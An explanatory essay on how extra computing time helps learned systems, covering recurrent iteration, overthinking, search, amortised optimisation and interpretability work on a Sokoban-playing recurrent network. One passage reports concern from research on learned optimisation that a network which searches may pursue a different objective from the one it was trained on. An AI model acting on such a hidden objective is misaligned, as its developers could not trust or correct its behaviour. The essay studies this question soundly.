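# When more computing time improves a learned system's answer: repeated recurrent steps, optimisation, search and simulation

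## What it means to benefit from more computing time

A learned system is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has fitted to data. After training, many such systems do the same amount of computation for every question. An image classifier, for example, passes each picture through its layers once and reports a label, however hard the picture is. Other systems can compute for longer before they answer. A chess program can examine more moves, a language model can write out more reasoning, and a network that repeats one of its layers can repeat it more often. The extra time improves the answers of some of these systems, but the answers of others stay the same or get worse.

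Computer scientists had studied the same property in ordinary programs. An anytime algorithm can return an answer whenever it is stopped, and its answers tend to improve the longer it runs. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveyed the use of these algorithms in settings where computing the best possible answer is infeasible or not worth the computation. Designers can often prove that a hand-written algorithm's later answers are at least as good as its earlier ones. Learned updates rarely come with such a proof, so researchers usually have to run them for longer to check whether the answers improve.

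### More steps on an unchanged problem

The simplest learned system with an adjustable running time is a recurrent network, which applies the same learned update again and again to an internal state:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x)

Here x is the problem, f is the update, and h(t) is the state (in practice, a long list of numbers) after f has been applied t times. Each application is an iteration, and the weights of f stay the same throughout. A separate learned function, the readout, turns the state into an answer. The formula doesn't set the number of iterations, so the same weights can run for ten or a thousand, whereas a network of thirty separately trained layers has no weights for a thirty-first step. *DART* (2026), a paper on training recurrent networks to learn algorithms, argues that these networks suit problems of varying difficulty because the depth of the computation can follow the complexity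 of the input.

The older and more familiar use of recurrent networks is to read sequences, with the slightly different formula h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t)), where x(t) is a new piece of input at each step. More steps then provide more information as well as more computation. Suppose the task is to say whether a string of 32 bits contains an odd number of ones. If a network reads one bit per step and stops at step 20, it has ignored twelve bits. The step count measures computing time alone only if the network receives the whole string at every step, because it can then run for 20, 32 or 200 steps on the same evidence.

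Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, separated the two quantities in networks that read sequences. His method allows several updates between receiving an input and emitting an output, and the network learns how many to take. Performance improved greatly on four synthetic tasks (parity, logic operations, adding integers and sorting numbers) but only a little on predicting the characters of Wikipedia text. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the same number of updates for every input and matched the adaptive method on the tasks they studied. The extra updates seem to have mattered more than how they were allocated. But these comparisons were between networks trained with different allowances of steps, so they don't show whether a network that has already been trained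 would improve if it ran for longer.

A trained system benefits from more computing time if its accuracy on a fixed set of problems rises as the number of steps grows, with no new data and no change to its weights. The gain may appear only on hard problems, since easy ones leave little room for improvement, so experimenters often test a network on harder problems than those in its training data. *DART* mentions two ways to make a problem harder: increasing its size and giving less information in its statement. Solving problems harder than those in training, here by using more steps, is called extrapolation.

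The rule for choosing which iteration supplies the answer also affects the result. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) ran recurrent networks for extra iterations on harder problems and found that a network's confidence was a good surrogate for correctness, so it took the answer from the iteration with the highest confidence. This is a sensible way to get good answers, but it can hide a decline. If accuracy peaks at iteration 40 and collapses by iteration 200, a good confidence rule will still return the answer from iteration 40. This decline is called overthinking, which *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) describes as a predicted solution that becomes progressively worse after too many iterations. Detecting it requires scoring the last iteration's answer as well as the selected one.

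### Why repetition alone is not progress

Two recurrences on a single number show how differently the same form of computation can behave. Both come from Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. One adds 1 at every iteration:

z(t+1) = z(t) + 1

From 0 it runs 1, 2, 3, and from 5 it runs 6, 7, 8. It drifts for ever, and its value always depends on where it started and how long it has run. The other averages the current value with 1:

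z(t+1) = (z(t) + 1)/2

Repeatedly applying the update z(t+1) = (z(t) + 1)/2 gives 5, 3, 2, 1.5 when starting from 9, and −3, −1, 0, 0.5 when starting from −7. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives z(t+1) − 1 = (z(t) − 1)/2, so the distance to 1 halves at every step, whatever the starting value. After ten steps, the sequence from 9 is within 0.01 of 1. The number 1 is a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged.

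The adding rule can still give the right answer if it is stopped at the right iteration. Started at 0, it reaches 7 after exactly seven iterations, so if the right answer is 7, stopping there gives a perfect score, but an eighth iteration makes the answer wrong. A recurrent network that is always trained with a readout at the same iteration can learn this type of computation, because the training doesn't penalise later changes to the state.

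An update that settles can still settle on a wrong answer. The averaging rule, for example, goes to 1 whatever the problem is. The point where the update settles must depend on the problem, as in z(t+1) = (z(t) + x)/2, which settles at x. This is why the update f takes x at every iteration, which is called input injection or recall. Anil and colleagues use the term path independence for reaching the same long-run behaviour from any starting state, and they measured it in trained networks. They point out that a path-independent rule would lose the information about the problem if that information entered only through the starting state. Even with input injection, training still has to make the update settle at the correct answer.

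The same paper contrasts two larger computations. Gradient descent on a convex objective moves step by step down a bowl-shaped surface with no higher local minima to get stuck in, and the number of steps measures only how much computation has been done. On a harder instance, such as a long, narrow bowl, progress is slow, but more steps make up for it. A weather simulation also repeats one update many times, but each step advances the simulated time. Running it past Thursday produces Friday's weather without making Thursday's forecast more accurate. A forecaster with computing time to spare could use a finer grid instead.

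### One example of search

There is another way to turn time into accuracy, and it needs no settling at all. Suppose a process guesses at the answer to a problem, each guess is right with chance 0.01 independently of the others, and a perfect checker keeps a correct guess when one turns up. The chance that all of n guesses fail is 0.99 to the power n, so the chance of success is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 1% for one guess, about 63% for 100 and about 99% for 500. The guesser has learned nothing along the way. Its five-hundredth guess is as poor as its first.

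If there is no checker and each new guess replaces the old one, the current guess always has a 1% chance of being right, however many steps the process runs. Over 500 steps, the process almost certainly produces the correct answer at least once, but then replaces it with the next guess.

Real checkers make mistakes, which limits the accuracy that more guessing can reach. If each guess has a 1% chance of being correct, the checker accepts every correct guess and 1% of wrong ones, and the process stops at the first accepted guess, then each guess has a 0.01 chance of being correct and accepted and a 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 chance of being wrong and accepted. Accuracy therefore rises to about 50% with more guesses and goes no higher. More guesses also help less if the guesser repeats the same few errors, because 500 guesses may then contain only a handful of different answers. If the guesser can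 never produce the correct answer to a problem, even a perfect checker cannot find it.

### Search, run-time optimisation and simulation

Search here means generating several candidate answers or plans, evaluating them, and choosing among them. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) describes the usual examples in nearly the same way, and adds that the evaluations are typically used to refine later candidates. It counts Monte Carlo tree search (a method game programs use to explore possible moves) as a clear case, and natural selection and gradient descent as disputed ones. The evaluator, which scores the candidates, may be a perfect checker, a learned estimate of who is winning, or something in between.

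Run-time optimisation improves one candidate step by step on the present problem, guided by an explicit objective. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes the problem as finding the y that minimises f(y; x). In this notation f is the objective, a score for answer y on problem x, and no longer the update of a network. The standard procedure starts from some y and repeatedly moves it a little way downhill:

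y(t) = y(t−1) − α ∇f(y(t−1); x)

where ∇f is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The averaging recurrence is an instance of this. With the objective (z − 1)²/2 the gradient is z − 1, and a step size of one half gives z − (z − 1)/2, which is (z + 1)/2.

Counterfactual simulation uses a model of the world to predict what would follow from actions not taken. A chess program does this when it works out the position after a move it may never play.

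Optimisation, search and simulation overlap. Tree search often relies on simulation to produce the positions it evaluates, and one can regard optimisation as a local search in which each new candidate lies close to the last. Search and simulation can also occur separately. Someone trying combinations on a lock is searching without a model of the world, while a weather forecast is a simulation that involves no choice between options. Recurrence overlaps with all three as well. For example, Amos describes methods that replace the hand-written descent step with a recurrent network that takes in the current gradient and outputs the next step, so the network is also a run-time optimiser.

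### Working the answer out, or having learned it

All these procedures compute each answer from scratch. The alternative is amortised computation, which answers using a mapping learned in advance. The computation is done mostly during training, and every later use benefits from it. Amos distinguishes fully amortised models, which map the problem to a solution without accessing the objective, from semi-amortised models, which do access it, typically over several iterations. He reports an example using a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses data and reconstructs it) trained on images of handwritten digits. The learned mapping handled a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. However, a one-pass mapping can't benefit from more time, because running it again on the same problem gives the same answer.

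In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge distinguishes two kinds of optimiser. A direct optimiser computes its response to each new situation by optimising some objective, as a game program does when it searches from the current board position. An amortised optimiser fits a function to a dataset of problems and solutions, then answers new problems by evaluating that function. A reader of the post restated the contrast more cleanly as minimising over answers now versus having minimised over weights earlier. The same comment thread gives an example from language models. Given a learned scorer of outputs, one can train the model until a single output tends to score well, which takes computation in advance, or leave the model unchanged, generate many outputs and keep those that score well, which takes extra computation for every question.

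Millidge also expected that, with unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortised one would find the best summary of its training data. One commenter replied that this depends on how the computation is used, since it could also produce more training data. The reply seems fair, as the claim about direct optimisers concerns computation at the time of answering.

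The main objection is that direct and amortised optimisation are not two separate classes. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), a sympathetic restatement of the post, describes them instead as two ends of a spectrum, because sophisticated systems mix the approaches. A planner can start from a learned policy's suggestions and use a learned estimate of value to cut off unpromising branches, as in the Go program AlphaGo. Millidge had described such hybrids himself. A commenter on the restatement went further, arguing that a system could learn a standard direct optimisation algorithm from data, in which case evaluating the learned function would be carrying out the search.

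I think the objection is only partly right about whole systems, but the distinction remains useful for their components. *Iterative Amortized Inference* sorts learning methods by whether they amortise a starting point, an update or the entire mapping from problem to prediction. A recurrent network amortises the update, but it may still have to apply that update many times to reach an answer. We can know that training produced the update without knowing whether the hundredth iteration will improve on the tenth.

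### Defining planning by behaviour or by mechanism

Whether a system is planning when its answers improve with more computing time depends on the definition of planning. A behavioural definition is based on what the system does, such as reaching goals from many starting points, coping with obstacles or, in one test on a puzzle-playing network, doing better after a pause. A mechanistic definition requires a particular computation inside the system. Neither is generally accepted, and *Defining optimization*, a page on research into the foundations of agency, says that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

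*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known mechanistic definition of an optimiser. A system is an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Planning algorithms meet this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none. Similarly, an image classifier is produced by optimisation but generally does not perform it. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned about safety, because a network that searches may use a different objective from the one its programmers trained it on.

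Alex Flint instead defines an optimising system by its behaviour, as any physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a broad range of starting points, despite disturbances. The averaging recurrence fits this definition because it heads for 1 from any starting point, even if it is disturbed halfway. NicholasKees and janus see a difficulty in applying such a definition to the inside of a network, because an image classifier also narrows a huge variety of pictures down to one label, and that does not seem to be the kind of optimisation people have in mind.

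Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP that he looks at a model's internals because a model that searches and one that runs on a bundle of heuristics can produce identical results in training and then generalise very differently. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, countered that training itself selects mostly on behaviour. Hubinger agreed, but said that when two models behave the same, something else must determine which one training produces.

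The averaging rule illustrates his point. One program stores the objective (z − 1)²/2, computes its gradient and subtracts half the gradient from z. Another averages z with 1 and stores no objective. Starting from the same value, they print the same numbers. If someone replaces the objective with (z − 4)²/2, the first program moves towards 4, but the second has no objective to replace. NicholasKees and janus call this ability to redirect a program by changing its objective retargetability, and suggest looking for it as a sign of learned search.

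The mechanistic definition also has problems. A strict reading might exclude human beings, since presumably no part of the brain holds an explicit objective that the rest maximises. Investigators may miss some forms of search. A chess player, for example, can consider threats that any good plan must answer, rather than complete plans. How architecture affects search is still disputed. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, ordinarily has a fixed number of layers with separate weights, so NicholasKees and janus argue that it would have to learn an evaluation routine anew for each layer that uses one. A recurrent network can reuse a single copy, which makes recurrence convenient for search, though some of Millidge's readers doubt that search requires it.

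### Four questions for any such process

A curve of accuracy against steps should come with a description of the computation that produced it, starting with how the system generates new candidates. These may be independent guesses, small changes to the last candidate, moves proposed by a learned policy, or successive states of a network. If that method can't produce a correct answer, more computing time won't help.

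Tree search usually evaluates states with a separate component that one can inspect or replace. A recurrent network may have no such evaluator, in which case any tendency towards better states has to come from the update itself, just as the movement towards 1 comes from the averaging rule.

The third question is what the system keeps as it computes. The guesser with a checker needs to store one good answer. A network that overwrites its state has to preserve whatever is already right while it changes the rest. A game program may keep a record of every branch it has explored.

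Finally, a process that keeps running may reach a fixed point, cycle, drift away, or continue to find candidates that fool an imperfect evaluator. Work on anytime algorithms distinguishes interruptible algorithms, which find some solution quickly and improve it for as long as they run, from contract algorithms, which are given their deadline in advance and need only have a solution ready by then. A recurrent network that has always trained with the same number of iterations has in effect been trained as a contract algorithm, so its behaviour beyond that number should be tested.

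## A puzzle-playing network that gains from waiting, and one that does not

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained recurrent networks to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. After training, they let each network compute for up to ten extra steps before its first move and counted the levels it solved. Networks with a grid-shaped memory solved more levels with the extra steps, but a more standard recurrent network did not.

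The researchers, at DeepMind, trained the networks by model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which actions to take, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. They asked whether planning could arise anyway. They defined planning by behaviour, so a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and make good use of extra thinking time. The waiting test addresses the last of these.

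### Why Sokoban rewards foresight

A Sokoban player walks around a walled grid and tries to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner isn't a target, the player can no longer solve the level but can keep moving. Other mistakes are harder to foresee. For example, a box on one target may block the only corridor to another.

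In Sokoban, a wrong push can make the level unsolvable, unlike a wrong turn in an ordinary maze, which only takes time to undo. A player therefore benefits from working out more of the solution before pushing a box.

The levels were 10 × 10 grids with four boxes. A network received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target and −1 for taking one off, and it lost 0.01 at every step. Guez and colleagues prepared three sets of levels. The unfiltered set had 900,000 levels for training and 100,000 for testing. To make the medium set, they trained a small network, wiped its memory after every move, and kept new levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. The hard set contained 3,332 levels that a stronger network had failed to solve.

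The waiting test used medium levels, which a network cannot solve if it must restart its computation at every move. Carrying an unfinished computation over to the next move therefore probably helps on many of them.

### The DRC network and the LSTM

The network that gained is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network whose state includes memory cells controlled by gates, which are learned values between 0 and 1. Each update of a cell c has the form

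c(new) = forget gate × c(old) + input gate × proposed value

The cell keeps its current value when the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, and takes the proposed value when these settings are reversed. The network can therefore preserve one part of its state while changing another.

In a fully connected LSTM, any number in the state can affect any other, and no number belongs to a particular place on the board. A convolutional LSTM arranges its state like the board. Each square has 32 memory cells, which update based on the state at that square and its eight neighbours. The same weights apply at every square, so what the network learns about pushing a box in one place can apply elsewhere.

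DRC(D, N) denotes a stack of D such layers, each with its own weights, that runs N times before every move. In DRC(3,3), the main version, one iteration passes the state through three layers, and the network does three iterations per move. If i(t) is the encoded picture of the board at move t and f is one pass through the stack, then

s(t) = f(f(f(s(t−1), i(t)), i(t)), i(t))

Every layer receives the picture at every iteration, so DRC has input injection. The state s(t) then carries over to the next move. Information can travel one square further at each layer, for up to nine squares per move. A shortcut called pool-and-inject also sends a summary of the whole board to every square.

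A thinking step changes only s, not i(t). Ten thinking steps give DRC(3,3) 30 more iterations, with the same weights and no new information about the level.

The fully connected LSTM received a much cruder representation of the board. The encoder produced 3,200 numbers (32 for each of the 100 squares), but a further layer compressed these to 200 before they reached the LSTM. Each LSTM layer had 200 units, whereas a DRC layer has 3,200 memory cells.

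### What waiting did

Guez and colleagues tested five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium levels. When forced to wait, the DRC networks solved about 5 percentage points more of the levels, while the LSTM showed no such improvement. They concluded that DRC had learned a strategy that it refines by repeating the same step.

Even without waiting, the two types of network differed greatly in skill. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered test levels, while an LSTM with three layers and three iterations per move solved 74%. The LSTM in the waiting test was smaller, with one layer and one iteration per move, and was probably no stronger. A network that can't find a route for its second box has no partial solution for further iterations to complete. The LSTM may therefore have failed to gain from waiting because of something about fully connected memory, or only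 because it played poorly to begin with.

### Replications

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) for about two billion steps. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), their plain-language account of the same project, describes a level that the network solves if it waits but makes unsolvable if it starts at once. Even when it isn't made to wait, the network sometimes walks in a circle before pushing anything, which also gives it extra iterations.

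In its summary of DeepMind's work, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the 4.7-point gain as the result of presenting the first picture ten times. But DeepMind reported a gain of about 5 points with up to ten steps, and FAR.AI measured 4.7 points with six. The later paper seems to have combined the two results.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained another DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, giving it a symbolic description of an 8 × 8 board instead of a picture. They tested zero to five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels, and the network did better on both sets when it waited. The two replications share a co-author but used separately trained networks and different inputs, so the gain doesn't depend on a single training run.

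### Why DRC gained and the LSTM did not

Later results suggest that DRC(3,3) didn't gain from waiting simply because it was trained to repeat its update within each move, while the LSTM in the waiting test ran only once per move. Bush and colleagues trained DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and no repeats within a move, and it solved an extra 5.3% of medium levels after five thinking steps. DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine repeats, solved an extra 0.8%. The number of extra iterations doesn't predict the gain either, since five thinking steps gave DRC(1,9) 45 more iterations and DRC(9,1) only five. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a gain for DRC(1,1), which has a single layer and runs it once per move.

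Training may have prepared even these networks for waiting. A network's state carries over between moves, and Guez and colleagues propagated errors back through 20 moves at a time, so training could reward computations that took several moves. The network also had to produce a usable move at each step while most of the board stayed the same, which is not very different from a thinking step. But the LSTM also carried its state over, so this can't by itself explain why only DRC gained.

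The grid-shaped memory is a more promising explanation. Local updates could extend a partial route by about a square at a time, in several parts of the board at once, so further iterations would make the route longer. The comparison between DRC(1,1) and LSTM(1,1) supports this, because the two have the same number of layers and iterations per move. But they also differ in memory size and in how much of the board the encoder preserves, and nobody varied these separately in the waiting test.

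Guez and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing parts of the network and retraining it. Replacing the convolutional layers with fully connected ones made the network play poorly. Removing pool-and-inject slowed early learning but left the final score unchanged. A convolutional network without gates was unstable, while a gated one without separate memory cells performed nearly as well as the full design. When each network made nine layer updates per move, stacking layers alone eventually matched stacking and repeating together, while repeating alone did worse. Each score was the share of levels solved in ordinary play, so these results show what helps a network learn Sokoban but not what makes a trained network improve while it waits.

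Capacity is hard to judge from the published numbers. Guez and colleagues listed about 2.0 million weights for DRC(3,3) and 2.2 million for the three-layer LSTM, which would suggest that the LSTM didn't fail because it had too few weights. But Taufeeque and colleagues counted 1.29 million in their reconstruction of DRC(3,3), and Guez and colleagues told them that some of the printed counts were typographical errors. DRC also had a clearly larger memory, which is separate from the number of weights.

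One plausible explanation is that the LSTM is simply too weak a player to gain from waiting. DRC networks don't gain from waiting at the start of their training either. Bush and colleagues tested one every million steps over its first 50 million and found that the benefit became reliable only once the network had developed suitable internal representations. In the FAR.AI training run, most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps. An undertrained DRC can therefore fail to gain from waiting, just as the LSTM does. A fairer test would match a partly trained DRC with an LSTM that solves the same share of levels, and make both wait. Guez and colleagues report no such comparison.

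In the DeepMind experiments, a ResNet, a deep image-processing network without recurrence, solved 96% of unfiltered levels, more than the LSTM or an agent with a built-in simulator (84%). But a ResNet keeps no state between moves, so waiting can't improve its play.

### How far waiting helps

In the FAR.AI tests, the gain from waiting was small and levelled off after about six thinking steps. Success fell slightly beyond 16 steps, a mild case of overthinking. Results on individual levels were less regular. Taufeeque and colleagues found one level that the network solved with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more. Another needed at least 32 steps, and a third needed 128. The average success rate can therefore stay flat as thinking time grows, even though the network solves some new levels and fails others it had solved before.

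Those three levels came from a test on human-designed puzzles, many of them larger than the training boards. The original readout works only on a 10 × 10 board, so the researchers replaced it with a simpler one that works at any size. The modified network solved 64 of the 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions. On most collections, two to four thinking steps gave some benefit, with no further gain from longer waits.

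They also built zig-zag levels, in which the player must push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The route is long but involves little puzzle-solving. The network solved every such level up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however long it waited. On the larger boards it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never completed the route. If each iteration reliably added another square to the route, waiting longer should have allowed the network to solve the larger boards.

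A later experiment suggests why it didn't. Taufeeque and colleagues identified weights that extend a planned path from one square to the next and multiplied them by 1.4, after which the network solved a 40 × 40 level. Because they changed the weights, this isn't a gain from computing time, but it suggests that long paths fade in the original network before they are complete, in which case extra iterations would have no stable path to extend.

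Guez and colleagues also compared the network with an explicit search on the hard set. DRC(9,1), trained on medium levels, solved 80% of the hard ones in under 48 minutes of computation. Levin tree search, a program that explores possible sequences of moves, used the small DRC(1,1) to suggest moves and solved 94%, but took ten hours.

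## What the puzzle network computes while it waits

During a thinking step, only the state of DRC(3,3) changes, so its better play must come from that state. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. both looked there for partly finished solutions and found box-pushing plans that improve while the network waits. Taufeeque et al. later traced much of this process to particular weights. Researchers still disagree about whether the process is a search.

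### Reading a plan from the state

A linear probe is a small classifier that investigators train on a network's internal numbers to find out what those numbers predict. The network itself stays as it was. If g is the list of numbers at one square of the board, the probe gives each possible answer k a score,

score(k) = w(k) · g

which is a weighted sum of the numbers in g, and picks the answer with the highest score.

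Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square, with "never" as a fifth option. Each probe used only the 32 memory cells at that square and had 160 weights, far too few to work out a Sokoban solution by itself. Its predictions were much more accurate than those of a similar probe trained on the raw description of the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares barely improved them, so the network seems to store each piece of the plan at the square it concerns. Together, the predicted pushes usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes a push is missing.

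Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on all three layers at once and tested them on hard levels. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of actual events the probe detects. The box probe scored 86.4% and correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. A probe for the agent's movements scored 72.3%.

A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information. For example, a number in the state might rise before every push to the right as a by-product of some other computation, without any later layer using it. A probe could read this number, but changing it would not affect play. Researchers therefore edit the state and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

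Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. They added the probe's weights for the desired direction to the state at the start of the long route,

g(new) = g + w(k)

and added the weights for "never" along the short route. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. On 200 levels about the agent's path, edits succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer. On another 200 about a box's path they succeeded 56% to 81% of the time. Edits of similar size with random weights succeeded 28% to 34% of the time on the first set and 4% to 32% on the second.

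These levels were easy to steer, since both routes led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues used hard levels from the standard collection and made the smallest edit that would raise the probe's score to a chosen value α:

h(new) = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h · p)

Here h is the state and p is the probe's weights for the desired direction. If the score is 12 and α is 30, the edit raises the score by 18. If the score is already above 30, the edit does nothing. Editing the box direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases on average. Edits that would push a box into an obvious dead end tended to fail, so the researchers also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing a dead end. This best-case success rate was 82.5%. The measure is more lenient because only one of the three attempts has to work, but the result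 suggests that many of the failures came from edits towards bad moves.

Edits to the agent's own path worked in only 7.1% of cases on average and 20.7% at best, much less often than in the tests by Bush and colleagues. Bush and colleagues edited several squares and repeated the edits over many moves, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, so the rest of the state still held the old plan. The agent's path also matters less while the agent is pushing a box, because the box's route determines where the agent walks.

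### A plan that grows

Researchers can also use the probes to follow a plan during a wait. Bush and colleagues gave their network five thinking steps, or 15 extra iterations, and found that the plan's F1 rose during them. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw F1 rise. They found that the planned routes grew longer too, and that plans improved even between the three iterations of a single move.

F1 here measures agreement with what the agent later does, so it would also rise if the network were settling on a bad plan. But the success rate shows that the plans get better. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the network solved after six thinking steps but failed without them. When it started at once, it put the first box on a target about four steps earlier than when it waited. Waiting seems to help by preventing early pushes that make the rest of the level impossible. Levels that needed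 more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions.

A network can have a plan that a probe can read and still gain nothing from waiting. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on the ResNet, which carries no state from one move to the next, and the probe scored 84.5%, about as high as the one on DRC. The ResNet builds its plan across its layers and computes it again from scratch at the next move, so its plans don't improve as the episode goes on, whereas DRC can start from the previous move's unfinished plan.

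### From the boxes and the targets towards each other

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan is visible without a probe. Each of DRC's three layers outputs 32 channels, and a channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that represent routes, which they called path channels. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square is due to move right. The other 37 channels mostly mark targets, pick out the next move, or have no clear meaning.

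The network updates these channels with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies around every square. A simplified board shows how the kernels build a route. The room has four columns and four rows, with walls all round, and (2, 3) means column 2 from the left, row 3 from the top. A box stands at (2, 2) and its target is at (4, 4). Wall blocks fill (3, 3) and (4, 3). The agent can solve the level by pushing the box down twice and then right twice. If it pushes the box right twice first, the box gets permanently stuck at (4, 2), with walls to its right and below.

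The network begins with short path segments at the box and the target. Kernels that respond to the picture raise both the "down" and "right" channels at (2, 2), because either could be the first push. They also raise "right" at (3, 4), because pushing the box right from there would put it on the target.

Plan extension kernels then lengthen the segments. A forward kernel copies a "right" value one square to the right, where the push would leave the box, so the segment at (2, 2) spreads to (3, 2). Likewise, the "down" segment spreads from (2, 2) to (2, 3). A backward kernel works back from the target, spreading "right" from (3, 4) to (2, 4). These kernels contain the Sokoban rule for how each push moves a box, although nobody gave the network a model of the game.

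Other kernels make turns by passing a value from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the straight ones, so a segment usually turns only when it can't continue straight. On this board, a push down from (2, 3) leaves the box at (2, 4), which the segment from the target has already reached, so the two segments join into a complete route.

The other segment, "right", fails because a box can go neither right nor down from (4, 2). The network puts negative values in the path channels at such obstacles. The weights in the extension kernels that extend a promising route also remove a failed one, because they carry negative values along a path just as they carry positive ones. The backward kernel carries the negative value from (4, 2) to (3, 2) and then to (2, 2), so the "right" segment fades from its far end back to the box.

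The network selects the first push at (2, 2), where "down" and "right" suppress each other. They start at similar strengths, but as "right" weakens, "down" suppresses what remains of it. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Other channels then compute how the agent must walk to make the pushes, and a last set of channels extracts the agent's next move.

The real network has several channels for each direction. Some cover roughly the next 10 steps and others the next 10 to 50. This lets the network handle two boxes that must cross the same square in different directions, because the later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over. Suppression acts only among the short-term channels, so it doesn't erase plans for later.

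Each kernel application moves information only one square, so longer routes take more iterations to build. On a 20 × 20 level, segments reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within the first four moves. On the training boards, which have 8 × 8 interiors, segments growing from both ends could often meet within a few moves. This fits the earlier finding that the benefit of waiting levels off after about six thinking steps.

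### Testing the mechanism

To check that the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information these channels had carried over from earlier, while still letting the network recompute them from the board and the other channels. This lowered the success rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels could explain only part of the difference.

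The researchers also tested individual parts of the mechanism. On one level, the network extended a path from the target until it hit a wall, then withdrew it and found another way round. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the failed path and planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this edit on 512 levels, at points where a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two competing routes both stayed active instead of one replacing the other.

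The memory cells mattered less than the design of an LSTM suggests. Replacing the cells' carried-over values with their averages lowered performance by 21%, and doing the same to the forget gate lowered it by under 3%. When the researchers replaced the layers' carried-over outputs with their averages, the network solved no puzzles. Kernels therefore preserve most of the plan between iterations by reading it and writing it again, which may be why Guez and colleagues lost so little performance when they removed the separate memory cells.

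This way of keeping a plan explains the failure on large boards, where the values shrink as a path gets longer. As a rough illustration, if a path keeps 0.9 of its strength at each square, it has about 12% left after 20 squares. Making the weights 1.2 times as large raises the factor to 1.08, so the path no longer fades. On one 40 × 40 level, paths in the original network faded out after 10 to 15 squares, but the network solved the level with larger weights. The paper's main text gives the scaling factor for that level as 1.4, but its appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows a run at 1.4 in which the plan got stuck in a loop. At 1.2, the network also solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 with the original weights. Larger factors also strengthen wrong paths, which the negative values may then fail to remove.

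Four more networks, trained separately, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most also showed the pattern of mutual suppression. In the main network, this pattern formed within the first 19 million of two billion training steps, early in the period when most of the benefit of waiting appeared. The account doesn't yet explain how the network decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

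### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues also studied how the agent walks in circles when nobody makes it wait. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, even though the agent loses 0.1 points for every move. Most cycles began in the first five steps of a level, when a hasty push does the most harm.

The plans at the start of these cycles were unusually poor. On hard levels, their F1 averaged 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes without a cycle. They then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside cycles, and grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37. A poor plan has more room to improve, which could explain some of this difference.

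Interventions give better evidence that the cycles serve as computing time. Forcing the agent to stand still for six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. Replacing a cycle with the same number of thinking steps also had much the same effect on the plan as the cycle itself. When the researchers did this at the point where the agent would have begun a cycle, it then followed its original course for at least 30 steps, the median solution length in the training set, in at least 60% of levels.

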